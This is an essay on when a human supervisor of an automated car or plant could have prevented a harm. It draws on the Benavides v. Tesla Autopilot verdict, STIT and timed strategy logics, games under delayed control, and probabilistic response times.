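One of the plaintiffs' experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation, but the judge let the jury decide. The theory is plausible because McGee would have had to steer, which gives a driver more reason to watch the road, though he might still have reached for the phone.

The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of the $129 million total is about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. If the jurors had accepted that McGee was the sole cause, Tesla would have owed nothing. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so the jury was assigning fault to someone who was no longer a party, which is one of the difficulties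 Sullivan foresaw.

The verdict is poor evidence on how much time a handover should allow. The car never issued McGee a takeover request after reaching its limits, and he was controlling the speed himself, so the jury did not have to decide whether 2 s or 5 s would have been enough. The case does show that jurors may hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver had ample time to prevent the harm.

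In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the verdict against Tesla, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla, arguing that ordinary consumers would not have expected a 2019 car to retake control from a driver who was steering and accelerating. It also warns that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make cars brake for hazards that do not exist. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive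 damages.

The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

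### Blame on the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

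A last clear chance rule could easily shift fault onto the human supervisor. Designers often make a human the final safeguard, so when a system fails, the human is usually the last person who could have acted. The requirement that the chance be clear should protect a driver who had too little time, but a court might treat an alert in the car's log as proof of a clear chance.

*Benavides* gives Elish's argument only limited support. McGee received two-thirds of the blame, but he was speeding, looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator, so he had far more control than the operators Elish is concerned with. Tesla also received part of the blame. The jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, which Marquette Law School also describes, cleared Tesla completely, but the driver had been drinking.

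A better test would be a series of verdicts on supervisors who were sober and attentive but had too little time. Experiments on how the public assigns blame come closer to that than either of these trials. Dividing fault lets jurors blame the manufacturer as well, but jurors who wrongly believe that 2 s is plenty of time to take over a car can still put most of the fault on the driver.

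## "Could have prevented" in logics of choice over time

A court has to decide whether someone could have prevented the harm, whether it applies the last clear chance rule or divides the fault. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define "could have prevented" exactly, mostly within STIT ("sees to it that") logic. On their view, a supervisor could have prevented a harm if, at some moment, the supervisor had a choice that would have ruled it out.

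### A tree of possible futures

STIT logic treats time as a tree with one past and many possible futures. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) gives the usual definitions. A moment is a point in the tree, and a history is a complete path through it, or one way events might unfold. An agent's choices at a moment divide the histories passing through that moment into groups. By choosing, the agent keeps one group and rules out the others, but other agents and later choices may still decide which history in the group comes about.

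The car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary lorry and needs 60 m to stop, a distance it covers in 2 s at that speed. The takeover request comes 7 s before the car would reach the lorry. To keep the tree small, we assume that the driver can start braking only 7, 4, 2 or 1 s before that moment, or not at all. This gives five histories, h1 to h5.

| Time before the lorry | Histories still open | If the driver brakes | If the driver waits | Can the driver still prevent the collision? |
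|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | h1 to h5 | h1: stops | h2 to h5 stay open | Yes |
| 4 s | h2 to h5 | h2: stops | h3 to h5 stay open | Yes |
| 2 s | h3 to h5 | h3: just stops | h4 and h5 stay open | Yes, for the last time |
| 1 s | h4 and h5 | h4: hits at 21 m/s | h5: hits at 30 m/s | No |

In this logic, the formula ◇[i]φ is true at a moment if agent i has a choice at that moment that guarantees φ. The driver can avoid the collision at 7, 4 and 2 s but no longer can at 1 s. The claim that the driver could have prevented the collision is therefore incomplete without a time. A prosecutor who makes the claim may be thinking of the request, while a defence lawyer who denies it may be thinking of the last second, and both would be right.

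The first of the two rules governing choices is that an agent cannot choose between histories that have not yet separated. Histories h2 to h5 all run through the moment 4 s before the lorry, so a driver who waits at 7 s has not chosen between them. Deciding at 7 s to brake at 4 s does not make that choice, because the driver still has to brake when the time comes.

Under the second rule, one agent's choice cannot remove another agent's choices at the same moment. If pressing the accelerator stops the cruise control from braking, as Tesla says happened in McGee's car, the tree has to show the press before the loss of braking.

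### Making a harm happen and letting it happen

An agent sees to it that φ, written [i]φ, if φ is true in every history of the group that the agent has chosen. On that definition alone, everyone would see to it that the sun rises. The definition of deliberately seeing to something therefore adds that the outcome must not already be settled, meaning true in every history still open:

i deliberately sees to it that φ = [i]φ and not □φ

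The symbol □ means "it is settled that". A driver who waits at 2 s deliberately sees to it that the car crashes, since h4 and h5 both end in a collision and h3 does not. "Deliberately" is a technical term and applies even if the driver is thinking about something else. A driver who waits at 4 s does not see to it that the car crashes, because h3 is still possible. At 1 s the collision is already settled, so waiting no longer counts as deliberately seeing to it that the car crashes.

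Supervisors rarely guarantee a harm in this sense, because the machine may still avert it. If the car has automatic brakes that might work, a driver who waits at 2 s has only let the collision happen. Lorini and Schwarzentruber, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Counterfactual Emotions*, define a weaker relation that covers such cases:

i could have prevented χ = χ and not [everyone except i]χ

In words, χ is true, but the choices of everyone else did not guarantee it. Lorini and Schwarzentruber needed the definition to analyse regret, which on their account requires a person to know that they could have prevented something unwelcome. In their example, two people care for a plant that dies if both water it or if neither does. When neither waters it, each could have prevented its death, because it would have lived if just one of them had watered it. The definition can apply to both people, unlike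 the last clear chance rule, which has to be applied to only one.

Holding the others' choices constant can also mean that no individual could have prevented the harm. Suppose that two operators must each close a valve to prevent a leak, and neither does. Neither could have prevented the leak, since closing one valve would not have helped while the other stayed open. Together they could have prevented it. Lorini and Schwarzentruber's definition covers groups, so it can express this, but a group's ability to prevent a harm does not imply that each member could have prevented it.

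They also state that anyone who could have prevented two things together could have prevented each of them separately, but their definition does not support this. Suppose that the driver waits at 1 s and the car hits the lorry at 30 m/s, killing a passenger who would have survived an impact at 21 m/s. The driver could have prevented "a collision and a death", because braking would have made that description false, but could not have prevented the collision.

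Lorini and Schwarzentruber's models contain a single round of choices, which together fix the outcome. In a tree, the choices at one moment usually leave several outcomes open. Applying the idea at a particular moment therefore requires that, given what the others do, the supervisor had a choice that excluded the harm. It isn't enough that the others failed to guarantee the harm, because at 7 s even waiting leaves histories in which the car stops.

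### Responsibility before and after the event

De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, extend these ideas from single choices to strategies. A strategy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation it may meet. The environment has a strategy too, which here covers the machine, the road and other people. They define three kinds of responsibility for a harm:

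- An agent has active responsibility if its strategy leads to the harm whatever the environment does, and the harm was avoidable under some other combination of strategies.
- An agent has passive responsibility if the harm occurs and another strategy would have avoided it against the same environment.
- Passive responsibility is inexcusable if that other strategy also avoids the harm in every environment in which the agent's own strategy does.

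Active responsibility corresponds to deliberately seeing to something, and passive responsibility to "could have prevented". An investigator can attribute responsibility after the event, or an agent can anticipate it beforehand. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) introduced anticipation so that an agent could check its plans for outcomes it might be responsible for. In De Giacomo and colleagues' version, an agent anticipates responsibility if it would be responsible in at least one possible environment.

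Suppose that the road may be dry, or so slippery that the car needs 120 m to stop, a distance it covers in 4 s at its initial speed. A driver who brakes at the request, 7 s before the lorry, stops in either case. A driver who plans to wait until 2 s before the lorry stops only if the road is dry. Because braking at once works whenever waiting does, and also when the road is slippery, the driver who waits can anticipate inexcusable passive responsibility before knowing what the road is like. If the road were certain to be dry, both strategies would work, and the driver who waits would not anticipate this responsibility.

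An agent has an excuse when the alternative would have done worse in other circumstances. In De Giacomo and colleagues' example, a robot looks after a plant on a day when it may rain, and one possible goal is for the plant to get water exactly once. The robot waters the plant in the morning, and it rains in the evening. Doing nothing would have met the goal, so the robot is passively responsible for the failure. But doing nothing would have failed on a dry day, so the robot's responsibility is not inexcusable.

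Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, compare attributing responsibility to a trial. The accuser names a strategy that would have prevented the harm, and the accusation is fully effective only if the agent had no reason to prefer what it did. They also hold that an agent is responsible for a set of harms only if a single strategy would have avoided all of them. A control-room operator who faces two alarms and has time to deal with only one may be responsible for either failure, but not for both together.

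These definitions require more information than investigators usually have after a real accident. The record shows what happened, but not how the environment would have responded if the agent had acted differently. De Giacomo and colleagues attribute passive responsibility to an agent if the agent would be responsible in at least one environment compatible with the record. This is hard on supervisors. A log may show that the driver never braked but not whether the brakes would have worked, and the driver is then responsible because they might have. A criminal court would need almost the opposite rule, holding the driver responsible only if the driver could have avoided the harm in every environment that the evidence leaves reasonably open.

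### Duties with deadlines

A supervisor's duty to intervene usually has a time limit. Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004), in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, analyse duties to meet one condition before another occurs. Someone violates such a duty if the second condition occurs while the first is still unmet.

Fulfilling a duty to act by a deadline is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing harm. Suppose the car's manual tells drivers to start braking within 4 s of a takeover request. If the request comes 7 s before the car would reach a lorry and the driver brakes after 4.5 s, the driver misses the deadline but stops in time. If the request comes 4 s before the car would reach the lorry and the driver brakes after 3 s, the driver meets the deadline but hits the lorry.

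A duty to stop before reaching the lorry would match the harm better, but the driver would violate it only when the car reached the lorry, about 2 s after losing the ability to comply. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, provide an algorithm that can check whether an agent is still able to fulfil all of its duties, given the facts. The check covers one moment at a time, so someone would have to repeat it as the car approached. It would start to fail just after the last moment at which the driver could stop in time.

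*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) includes operators for "at the next step" and "until" in its formal language. Counting steps expresses a fixed deadline, and "until" expresses open-ended duties, such as paying interest every year until one repays a loan. An agent's obligations at a given step depend on what has already happened, not on what anyone else does during that step.

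Takeover requests fit this scheme well, since a Level 3 driver's duty to take over begins at the step after the request. Rong and Ding use the same pattern for legal powers. For example, someone with an offer to buy a phone can accept it, creating a duty to pay and a duty to hand over the phone.

Their approach depends on the length of a step. With steps of one second, the logic cannot distinguish between two drivers who brake half a second apart, although that difference could decide whether the car stops in time. Shorter steps reduce the problem, but continuous time has no next step. Dignum and Kuiper (1998), in *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, found that definitions designed for discrete time could not handle deadlines in continuous time and developed a new framework for it.

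### Ability and opportunity

If "ought" implies "can", a driver who is unable to stop has no duty to stop. How far this excuses supervisors depends on what "can" means. van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, formalise ten readings of the principle, in a comparison that dates back to a 2020 conference. Three of the conditions they consider are particularly relevant to supervisors:

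- Ability means that the agent has a choice that guarantees the required outcome.
- Opportunity means that the outcome is still open, so it may or may not come about.
- Control means that the agent has one choice that guarantees the outcome and another that guarantees its opposite.

Van Berkel and Lyon leave time out of their models, but one can apply the three conditions at each moment of the tree. The required outcome is that the car avoids a collision. In the last row, a deer that may run off replaces the lorry.

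| Moment | Ability | Opportunity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s before the lorry | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 s before the lorry | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 s before the lorry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 s before the lorry | No | No | No |
| 1 s before a deer | No | Yes | No |

At 7 and 4 s the driver can guarantee that the car stops but cannot yet guarantee a collision, because a driver who waits can still brake later. A duty that required control would therefore begin only at the last possible moment, which is absurd. Van Berkel and Lyon themselves suggest that this reading may be too strong. Opportunity alone is too weak a requirement, because the driver would then have a duty to avoid the deer even when only the deer can still prevent the collision.

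Requiring both ability and opportunity gives a sensible answer at every moment in the table. The opportunity requirement matters when the outcome is certain anyway. If the car is bound to stop by itself, every choice the driver has "guarantees" that it stops, so the driver counts as able to stop it but has no opportunity to do so.

Two of the ten readings hold only that people ought to be able to do what they ought to do. Under these readings, a driver who gets a request too late may still have a duty to stop, and the driver's inability to do so is a fault in the situation. These readings offer the driver less protection, but they suggest that someone should have made it possible for the driver to comply.

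### Choices that take time

All these definitions share a weakness when applied to human supervisors, who cannot brake instantaneously. Lyon and van Berkel explain that the choice operator in traditional STIT logic is instantaneous and concerns what an agent can directly bring about at a given moment.

Suppose a driver needs 2.5 s to start braking, and the request comes 4 s before the lorry. According to the tree, the driver can prevent the collision at that moment and again 2 s later. In fact, the brakes would come on 1.5 s, or 45 m, before the lorry, and the car would hit it at 15 m/s. To avoid the collision, this driver would have to start responding at least 4.5 s before the lorry. From then until the point of no return 2.5 s later, the tree wrongly shows that the driver can prevent the collision.

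A defender of STIT logic could reply that the problem is the tree rather than the logic. At 4 s the driver's real choice is whether to start responding, and in a correct tree every history from there ends in a collision. This is a good reply, but drawing the correct tree requires knowing how long the driver takes to respond. If two experts disagree over whether that is 1.5 s or 2.5 s, each can draw a different tree, and the logic provides no way to determine which is correct.

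One repair is to give choices delayed effects. Rong and Ding note that an agent may have the power to bring something about two steps from now, written ◇[a]XXφ, where each X means "at the next step". If each step lasts half a second, a driver who needs 2.5 s has a choice that leads to braking five steps later. Rong and Ding discuss such formulas as a way to express legal powers, and they concede that the number of steps is somewhat arbitrary. If the formula were used for reaction times, it would also give the driver the same delay however urgent the situation was. Markkula and colleagues rejected that assumption after studying real crashes.

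Another repair takes account of what the agent knows. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen discuss a puzzle of Horty's in which someone hides a coin and a player wins €10 by betting on the correct side. One of the bets is certain to win, so ordinary STIT logic counts the player as able to win, even though the player does not know which bet it is. A driver who looks up and must swerve left or right without knowing which lane is clear is in the same position.

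Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's solution is to separate what an agent objectively ought to do from what it subjectively ought to do, and to require that the agent can knowingly do the latter. This deals well with alert latency. Before the alert, a driver who is looking away cannot tell whether there is a lorry ahead. Braking would be right if there is one and wrong if the road is clear, so the driver has no subjective duty to brake, even though the pedal is within reach.

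Once a driver has understood a takeover request, lack of knowledge no longer excuses a failure to act, but the driver still needs time to move their hands and feet to the controls. To account for that delay, the model has to limit how soon a strategy can take effect, as some logics of games with clocks do.

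## Strategies with deadlines and delayed reactions

Under a test from logics of strategy, a supervisor could have prevented a harm only if they had a strategy that was certain to avert it in time, whatever the machine, the road and other people did. This test is stricter than passive responsibility, which requires only that some other strategy would have averted the harm with the rest of the world held fixed.

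Suppose a driver has to swerve round a lorry, and another car occupies one of the two lanes beside it. There is always a safe swerve, but its direction depends on which lane is occupied. If the driver swerves right and crashes, it is clear afterwards that the left lane was free, so the driver is passively responsible. But a driver who couldn't tell which lane was free had no strategy that guaranteed safety, and so could not have prevented the crash in the stricter sense.

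### The ability operator

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced, has an operator for guaranteed success. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true in a state if the agents in group A have strategies that make γ true no matter what strategies the others follow. Here γ describes a course of events, using G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, give the example of two processes that cooperate so that a system never enters a failure state. The corresponding formula for a driver is:

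⟨⟨driver⟩⟩ G ¬collision

CTL*, an older logic without this operator, can express only whether all the agents together can prevent the failure. In the earlier deer example, the driver and the deer together can prevent a collision, but the driver alone cannot.

If the two sides take turns, a short calculation shows where the supervisor still has a guarantee. Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, describe it for a controller that plays against its environment:

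1. Mark every state in which the harm has occurred.
2. Mark each state in which the environment moves next and at least one of its moves leads to a marked state.
3. Mark each state in which the controller moves next and all of its moves lead to marked states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The controller stays safe by always moving from one unmarked state to another. If a lorry is standing in the lane, the driver's last unmarked state is the point of no return. With the deer, the driver can enter a marked state before a collision is certain, because the calculation assumes the worst about what the deer will do.

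### Adding a clock

In ATL, "eventually" has no time limit. Timed ATL adds one by attaching an interval to the operators. Arias, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic*, present it as a fragment of their own, richer logic, Strategic Timed CTL, which has this grammar:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ

γ ::= φ | ¬γ | γ ∧ γ | ∀Xγ | ∀γ U_I γ | ∃γ U_I γ | ∀γ R_I γ | ∃γ R_I γ

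The letter p stands for a basic statement, such as "the car is braking". The symbols ∀ and ∃ mean "in all" and "in some" of the histories that the strategy leaves open. R ("release") is for a condition that must hold until another event lifts it. I is an interval with whole-number limits, such as [0, 5]. A history satisfies φ U_I ψ if ψ becomes true at some time within I and φ is true until then. In Timed ATL, one temporal operator directly follows each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ and covers all histories, so ∀ is left out. For example:

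⟨⟨driver⟩⟩ (¬collision U_[0,5] braking)

This means that the driver can guarantee that the car starts braking within 5 s and does not collide before then. The 5 s run from the moment the formula is evaluated. If the takeover request comes 7 s before the car would reach the lorry, the right limit at that moment is 5 s, the length of the response window, and one second later it is 4 s. Anyone who uses the formula to judge a driver therefore has to decide at which moment to evaluate it.

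Strategic Timed CTL can also require a single strategy to meet several conditions. For example, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩(∀G ¬leak ∧ ∃F_[0,60] restart) means that a plant operator can prevent any leak while keeping a restart possible within 60 s. Arias and colleagues prove that Timed ATL cannot express every such combination. These combinations matter because many supervisors could prevent harm only by shutting everything down.

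A program that checks such formulas needs more time or memory as the model grows. How much more depends on what information the strategy can use:

| Logic | Strategy uses the whole current state | Strategy uses only current observations | Strategy uses current and past observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | Polynomial time | Polynomial time with help from a solver for hard search problems | No general algorithm |
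| Timed ATL, discrete time | Polynomial time | At least as hard as ATL, at most polynomial memory | No general algorithm |
| Strategic Timed CTL, continuous time | Polynomial memory | Polynomial memory | No general algorithm |

To check a memoryless strategy, Arias and colleagues' procedure guesses the strategy, deletes every transition that conflicts with it and runs an ordinary check on what remains. Adding a clock to such a strategy does not make checking much harder, but if the strategy has memory, no algorithm can answer every case.

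### What the supervisor can observe

A strategy that uses the whole current state can depend on facts the supervisor does not know. A Level 3 driver reading a book would count as able to brake the instant a load falls onto the road, before any takeover request. Arias and colleagues therefore also define strategies that depend only on what the agent observes. Under such a strategy, the driver must act the same way in any two situations that look alike to them.

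That restriction still allows the absurd strategy of braking all the time, which requires no information and ensures that the driver never hits a lorry ahead. To exclude it, the goal must also cover the rest of the driver's task, such as not stopping on a clear motorway.

The definition also fails to account for what the driver knows. Arias and colleagues test a strategy only from the agent's actual state, so a driver who cannot tell which lane is free still counts as able to avoid the lorry, just as the player in Horty's coin puzzle counts as able to win. Requiring a strategy that works from every state the driver cannot distinguish from the actual one fixes this.

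### Old information and late actions

The time limit in a formula does not include the supervisor's reaction time, and the obvious ways of adding it to the model don't work. In Arias and colleagues' discrete models, all the agents' moves at a given step take the same amount of time, so if a driver's response were a single move lasting 2.5 s, no other agent could start a new move until it ended.

In a continuous model, a clock could stop the driver from acting until 2.5 s after the request. After that, the modelled driver could act on information from the same instant, whereas real drivers act largely on what they saw before their hands and feet began to move.

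Games under delayed control avoid both problems. In the version that Chen and colleagues study, the controller chooses each action based on the state of the game a fixed number of moves earlier. They count the moves of both sides, so a delay of 2 covers one move by each. *Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Winter and Zimmermann, 2023) allows only even delays, which makes it easy to count in full rounds.

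A controller's information may be old, and its actions may take effect late. Chen and colleagues show that only the sum of these two delays affects what the controller can guarantee. A driver who sees the road as it was 1 s ago and needs 1.5 s to act can therefore guarantee the same outcomes as one who sees it as it is now and needs 2.5 s to act.

A controller that can win with a long delay can also win with a shorter one, by waiting before it acts. Each state therefore has a longest delay with which the controller can still win, unless the controller can win with every delay or with none. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this maximum the state's "controllability". For a supervisor, it would be the longest reaction time with which they could still guarantee that they prevent the harm. When the only danger is a fixed obstacle, this maximum is the response window.

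### Solving a game with a delay

One method turns the delayed game into an ordinary one by adding a queue. Each action joins the back of the queue and takes effect when it reaches the front. A state of the new game is a position in the old game plus the actions waiting in the queue, so the backward calculation works as before.

The drawback is that the new game is much larger. A driver who can carry on, brake, swerve left or swerve right has four possible actions at each step. With a delay of 10 full rounds, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible queues of actions for every position in the original game.

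Chen and colleagues' incremental algorithm avoids building this whole game. It first finds every safe action in each state with no delay, then lengthens the delay one move at a time. When the controller has to decide before the environment moves, the algorithm keeps only the actions that are safe whatever move the environment makes. It deletes states with no safe actions left, along with any actions that lead to them, and doesn't need to check these states again at longer delays. If the initial state has no safe actions left, the controller can't guarantee a win with that delay or any longer one.

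One test of the algorithm was a game in which a robot has to avoid a child in a room of 4 by 4 squares with two obstacles. The robot can stay safe by circling one of the obstacles. It can still guarantee its safety with a delay of 2 moves, but not with a delay of 3. Finding this out took about 1,059 s with the queue and 0.25 s with the incremental algorithm.

A controller acting on old information also has to remember its recent actions. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the controller has two actions, and each is unsafe in one particular position. With a delay of 2, the last position observed may not show which position comes next, but the controller can work that out from an action it has already chosen. Similarly, a plant operator who has ordered a valve to open needs to remember the order until the gauge responds, or they may give it twice.

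### A lorry in half-second steps

Chen and colleagues designed these games for machines, whose delays come from sensors, networks and image processing. The following example treats a human reaction time as the delay, which is a reconstruction and not their own application.

The car is again travelling at 30 m/s. It issues a takeover request 7 s before it would reach the lorry, and the response window is 5 s. Each step lasts 0.5 s and contains one move by the driver and one by the environment, so the window is 10 steps long.

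Chen and colleagues let the controller fill the queue before the game starts, which would allow a driver to fill it with "brake" and win however slowly they reacted. This driver was entitled to look away until the request, so the queue has to start full of "carry on" instead. The first action the driver chooses in response to the request then takes effect after the full delay.

With a delay of 5 steps, the driver starts braking when the lorry is 4.5 s away and stops easily. With 10 steps, the driver starts braking when it is 2 s away and stops just in time. With 11 steps, the driver starts braking when it is 1.5 s away, and the car hits the lorry at 15 m/s. The driver has a winning strategy for delays of up to 10 steps, which agrees with the basic test. Including the delay also corrects the STIT tree, in which a driver who needed 2.5 s to react still seemed able to prevent the collision when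 the lorry was 2 s away.

Delayed games can also represent a driver who keeps glancing away. Chen and colleagues show that a controller that sometimes misses updates can guarantee a win if and only if it could do so with information that was always as old as the longest gap allows. For example, a load might fall onto the road 7 s ahead of a Level 2 driver who gets no alert. If the driver never looks away for more than 2 s and needs 1.5 s to respond, the total delay is at most 3.5 s, or 7 steps, and the driver can always stop in time. If the glances last up to 4 s, the delay can reach 5.5 s, or 11 steps, and stopping in time is no longer guaranteed.

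### A free lane that becomes visible late

The games differ from the basic test when the right action depends on what the driver learns later. Suppose a coach is following so closely that the driver cannot safely brake and has to swerve. Another car is about to occupy one of the two neighbouring lanes, and the driver cannot see which lane will stay free until the lorry is 3 s away. As in the earlier example, the driver must start to swerve at least 1 s before reaching the lorry.

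The driver has 6 s from the takeover request to start the swerve, but only 2 s, or 4 steps, after the free lane becomes visible. A driver with a delay of 5 steps would have to choose a direction half a second before knowing which lane was free. The table shows when the driver can guarantee avoiding a collision.

| Driver's delay | Driver can brake | Only swerving is possible, free lane visible at the request | Only swerving is possible, free lane visible 3 s before the lorry |
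|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps (2 s) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 steps (2.5 s) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 steps (5 s) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 12 steps (6 s) | No | Yes | No |
| 13 steps (6.5 s) | No | Yes, if the request comes half a second earlier | No |

A driver who needs 2.5 s passes the basic test with 3.5 s to spare but has no winning strategy. An investigator who measured only the time from the request would wrongly conclude that this driver could certainly have avoided the lorry.

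The collision is not certain either, because the driver may guess correctly. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player calls heads or tails and the controller has to repeat the call. The controller always wins if there is no delay, but with any delay neither side has a strategy that is certain to win. In a safety game without delay, one side always has such a strategy. Delay can therefore create situations in which the driver cannot guarantee safety but a crash is not guaranteed either.

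Now suppose the coach drops back, so that braking is safe whichever lane is free. The safe actions are braking and swerving left if the left lane is free, or braking and swerving right if the right lane is free. Only braking is in both sets, so the incremental algorithm keeps it when comparing them. The driver can choose to brake at the request without knowing which lane is free, and wins with delays of up to 10 steps. With a delay of 11 or 12 steps, it is too late to brake, and a swerve would again be a guess.

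An emergency stop that is safe whatever the fault could help a plant operator, because they could press it before finding out what had gone wrong. Some systems, such as Level 4 cars, don't depend on quick human reactions. Fränzle, Winter and Zimmermann prove that a program can check whether a controller wins a safety game under every possible delay, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

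Engineers have already used delayed games to keep automated cars safe when their sensors are slow. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) introduces shields that guarantee safety when input data arrive late. A shield is a program that replaces a controller's unsafe actions with safe ones. *Towards Responsible AI* describes tests of such shields in a driving simulator, where they had to prevent collisions with pedestrians and with other cars at junctions.

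### Delays in continuous time

A continuous-time model doesn't require choosing a step length. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) extends delayed control to games in continuous time, where the controller schedules an action that takes effect some seconds later.

In their example, a box on a conveyor belt passes a drill and a paint station before reaching a piston, and spends 8 to 10 s at each. The controller has to kick the box off the belt while it is at the piston, and can schedule a kick either 13 or 22 s ahead. The box reaches the piston at most 20 s after arriving at the drill, and stays there until at least 24 s after that arrival. A kick scheduled 22 s ahead when the box arrives at the drill is therefore certain to succeed.

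If the box may instead spend between 6 and 10 s at each place, it could leave the piston after 18 s or arrive there only after 20 s. No strategy guarantees success, because the controller can no longer predict where the box will be, even though the delays are the same as before. A human supervisor may likewise cope with a 22 s delay in a slow, regular process but fail with a 2.5 s delay when driving in traffic.

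Larsen and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can solve all such games if the number of scheduled actions waiting to take effect is unlimited. With a limit, the games become solvable, though the time needed may grow doubly exponentially. The limit is realistic for people, who can plan only a few actions at once. Applying the method to people would still extend their work, because the delays they list are technical, such as slow motors, data transmission and safety checks.

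Human reaction times also vary, unlike a fixed delay. A driver who has already taken the wheel will probably react faster to the free lane than to the original request. An operator still dealing with one alarm may react more slowly to the next. Markkula and colleagues found that drivers also respond sooner in more urgent situations. An investigator would need at least a separate delay for each kind of event.

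### Whether a guarantee is too much to require

Few human abilities guarantee success. A good goalkeeper can save penalties without being certain of saving any particular one. If the model allows for brake failure, no driver has a strategy that is certain to stop the car, so no driver counts as responsible under the test.

A defender of the test could leave brake failure out of the model, arguing that drivers are entitled to rely on their brakes. This is reasonable, but the verdict then depends on which events the model includes. In the swerving example, a prosecutor who leaves out the car in the next lane will find that the driver could have prevented the crash, while a defence lawyer who adds a possible patch of ice will find that the driver could not have.

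The test also assumes the worst-case reaction time. Chen and colleagues show that a delay that varies up to a maximum is no better for guaranteeing safety than one that always equals the maximum. A driver who nearly always responds within 2 s but occasionally takes 6 s would therefore fail the test with a 5 s window. They acknowledge that a probabilistic model could support stronger guarantees than this worst-case one.

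Random choices can help when no strategy is certain to win. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2023) shows that they let a controller win some of these games with probability 1. It also shows that for any fraction between 0 and 1, there is a game in which the controller's best chance of winning is that fraction. A driver who has to swerve before seeing which of two lanes is free can pick one at random and have a 50% chance of being right, whichever lane is free.

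In another respect, the test is too lenient, because a winning strategy may exist that no human could find or follow. A novice pilot would count as able to save an aircraft if any sequence of control movements would save it, even one that only a test pilot could have worked out. One could restrict the test to strategies that the supervisor had learned or could reasonably be expected to find, but the logic does not determine which strategies qualify.

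Passing the test is therefore good evidence of ability when the winning strategy is simple. A driver who had 5 s, never needs more than 2 s and only had to press the brake could have prevented the collision on almost any account of ability. Failing the test is much weaker evidence of inability, because a driver with no winning strategy may still have had a nine in ten chance of avoiding the lorry, and the test does not distinguish that driver from one who had no chance.

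## Degrees of responsibility from the chance of reacting in time

Response times vary from person to person and from one occasion to the next. On a probabilistic view, whether a supervisor could have prevented a harm is therefore a matter of degree. The more likely they were to respond in time, the more responsible they are for a harm they failed to prevent. This view distinguishes between drivers whom the strict test treats alike.

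### The chance of a timely response

The chance of success is the probability that the person's response time T falls within the response window w:

chance of success = P(T ≤ w)

Calculating the chance of reacting in time requires a distribution of response times. These distributions usually have a long tail on the slow side, because nobody can respond much faster than the typical person but a few people take far longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a normal bell curve, has this shape. It is defined by the median response time and the standard deviation of the logarithm of response time.

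Suppose that the median in the lorry example is 2.5 s and the log standard deviation is 0.45. These values are illustrative. Half of all responses then take longer than 2.5 s, and one in twenty takes longer than about 5.2 s. The chance of success is

P(T ≤ w) = Φ(ln(w ÷ 2.5) ÷ 0.45)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a 5 s window, ln 2 is 0.693, dividing by 0.45 gives 1.54, and Φ(1.54) is 0.94. The table assumes, as before, that the lorry is 7 s away when the car could first have given the alert.

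| Alert latency | Response window | Chance of braking in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 s | 0.94 |
| 1 s | 4 s | 0.85 |
| 2 s | 3 s | 0.66 |
| 3 s | 2 s | 0.31 |
| 4 s | 1 s | 0.02 |

The first second of latency lowers the chance by 9 percentage points and the third lowers it by 35. Other delays also matter more when the window is short. A half-second lag in the brakes reduces the chance from 0.94 to 0.90 with a 5 s window, but from 0.31 to 0.13 with a 2 s window.

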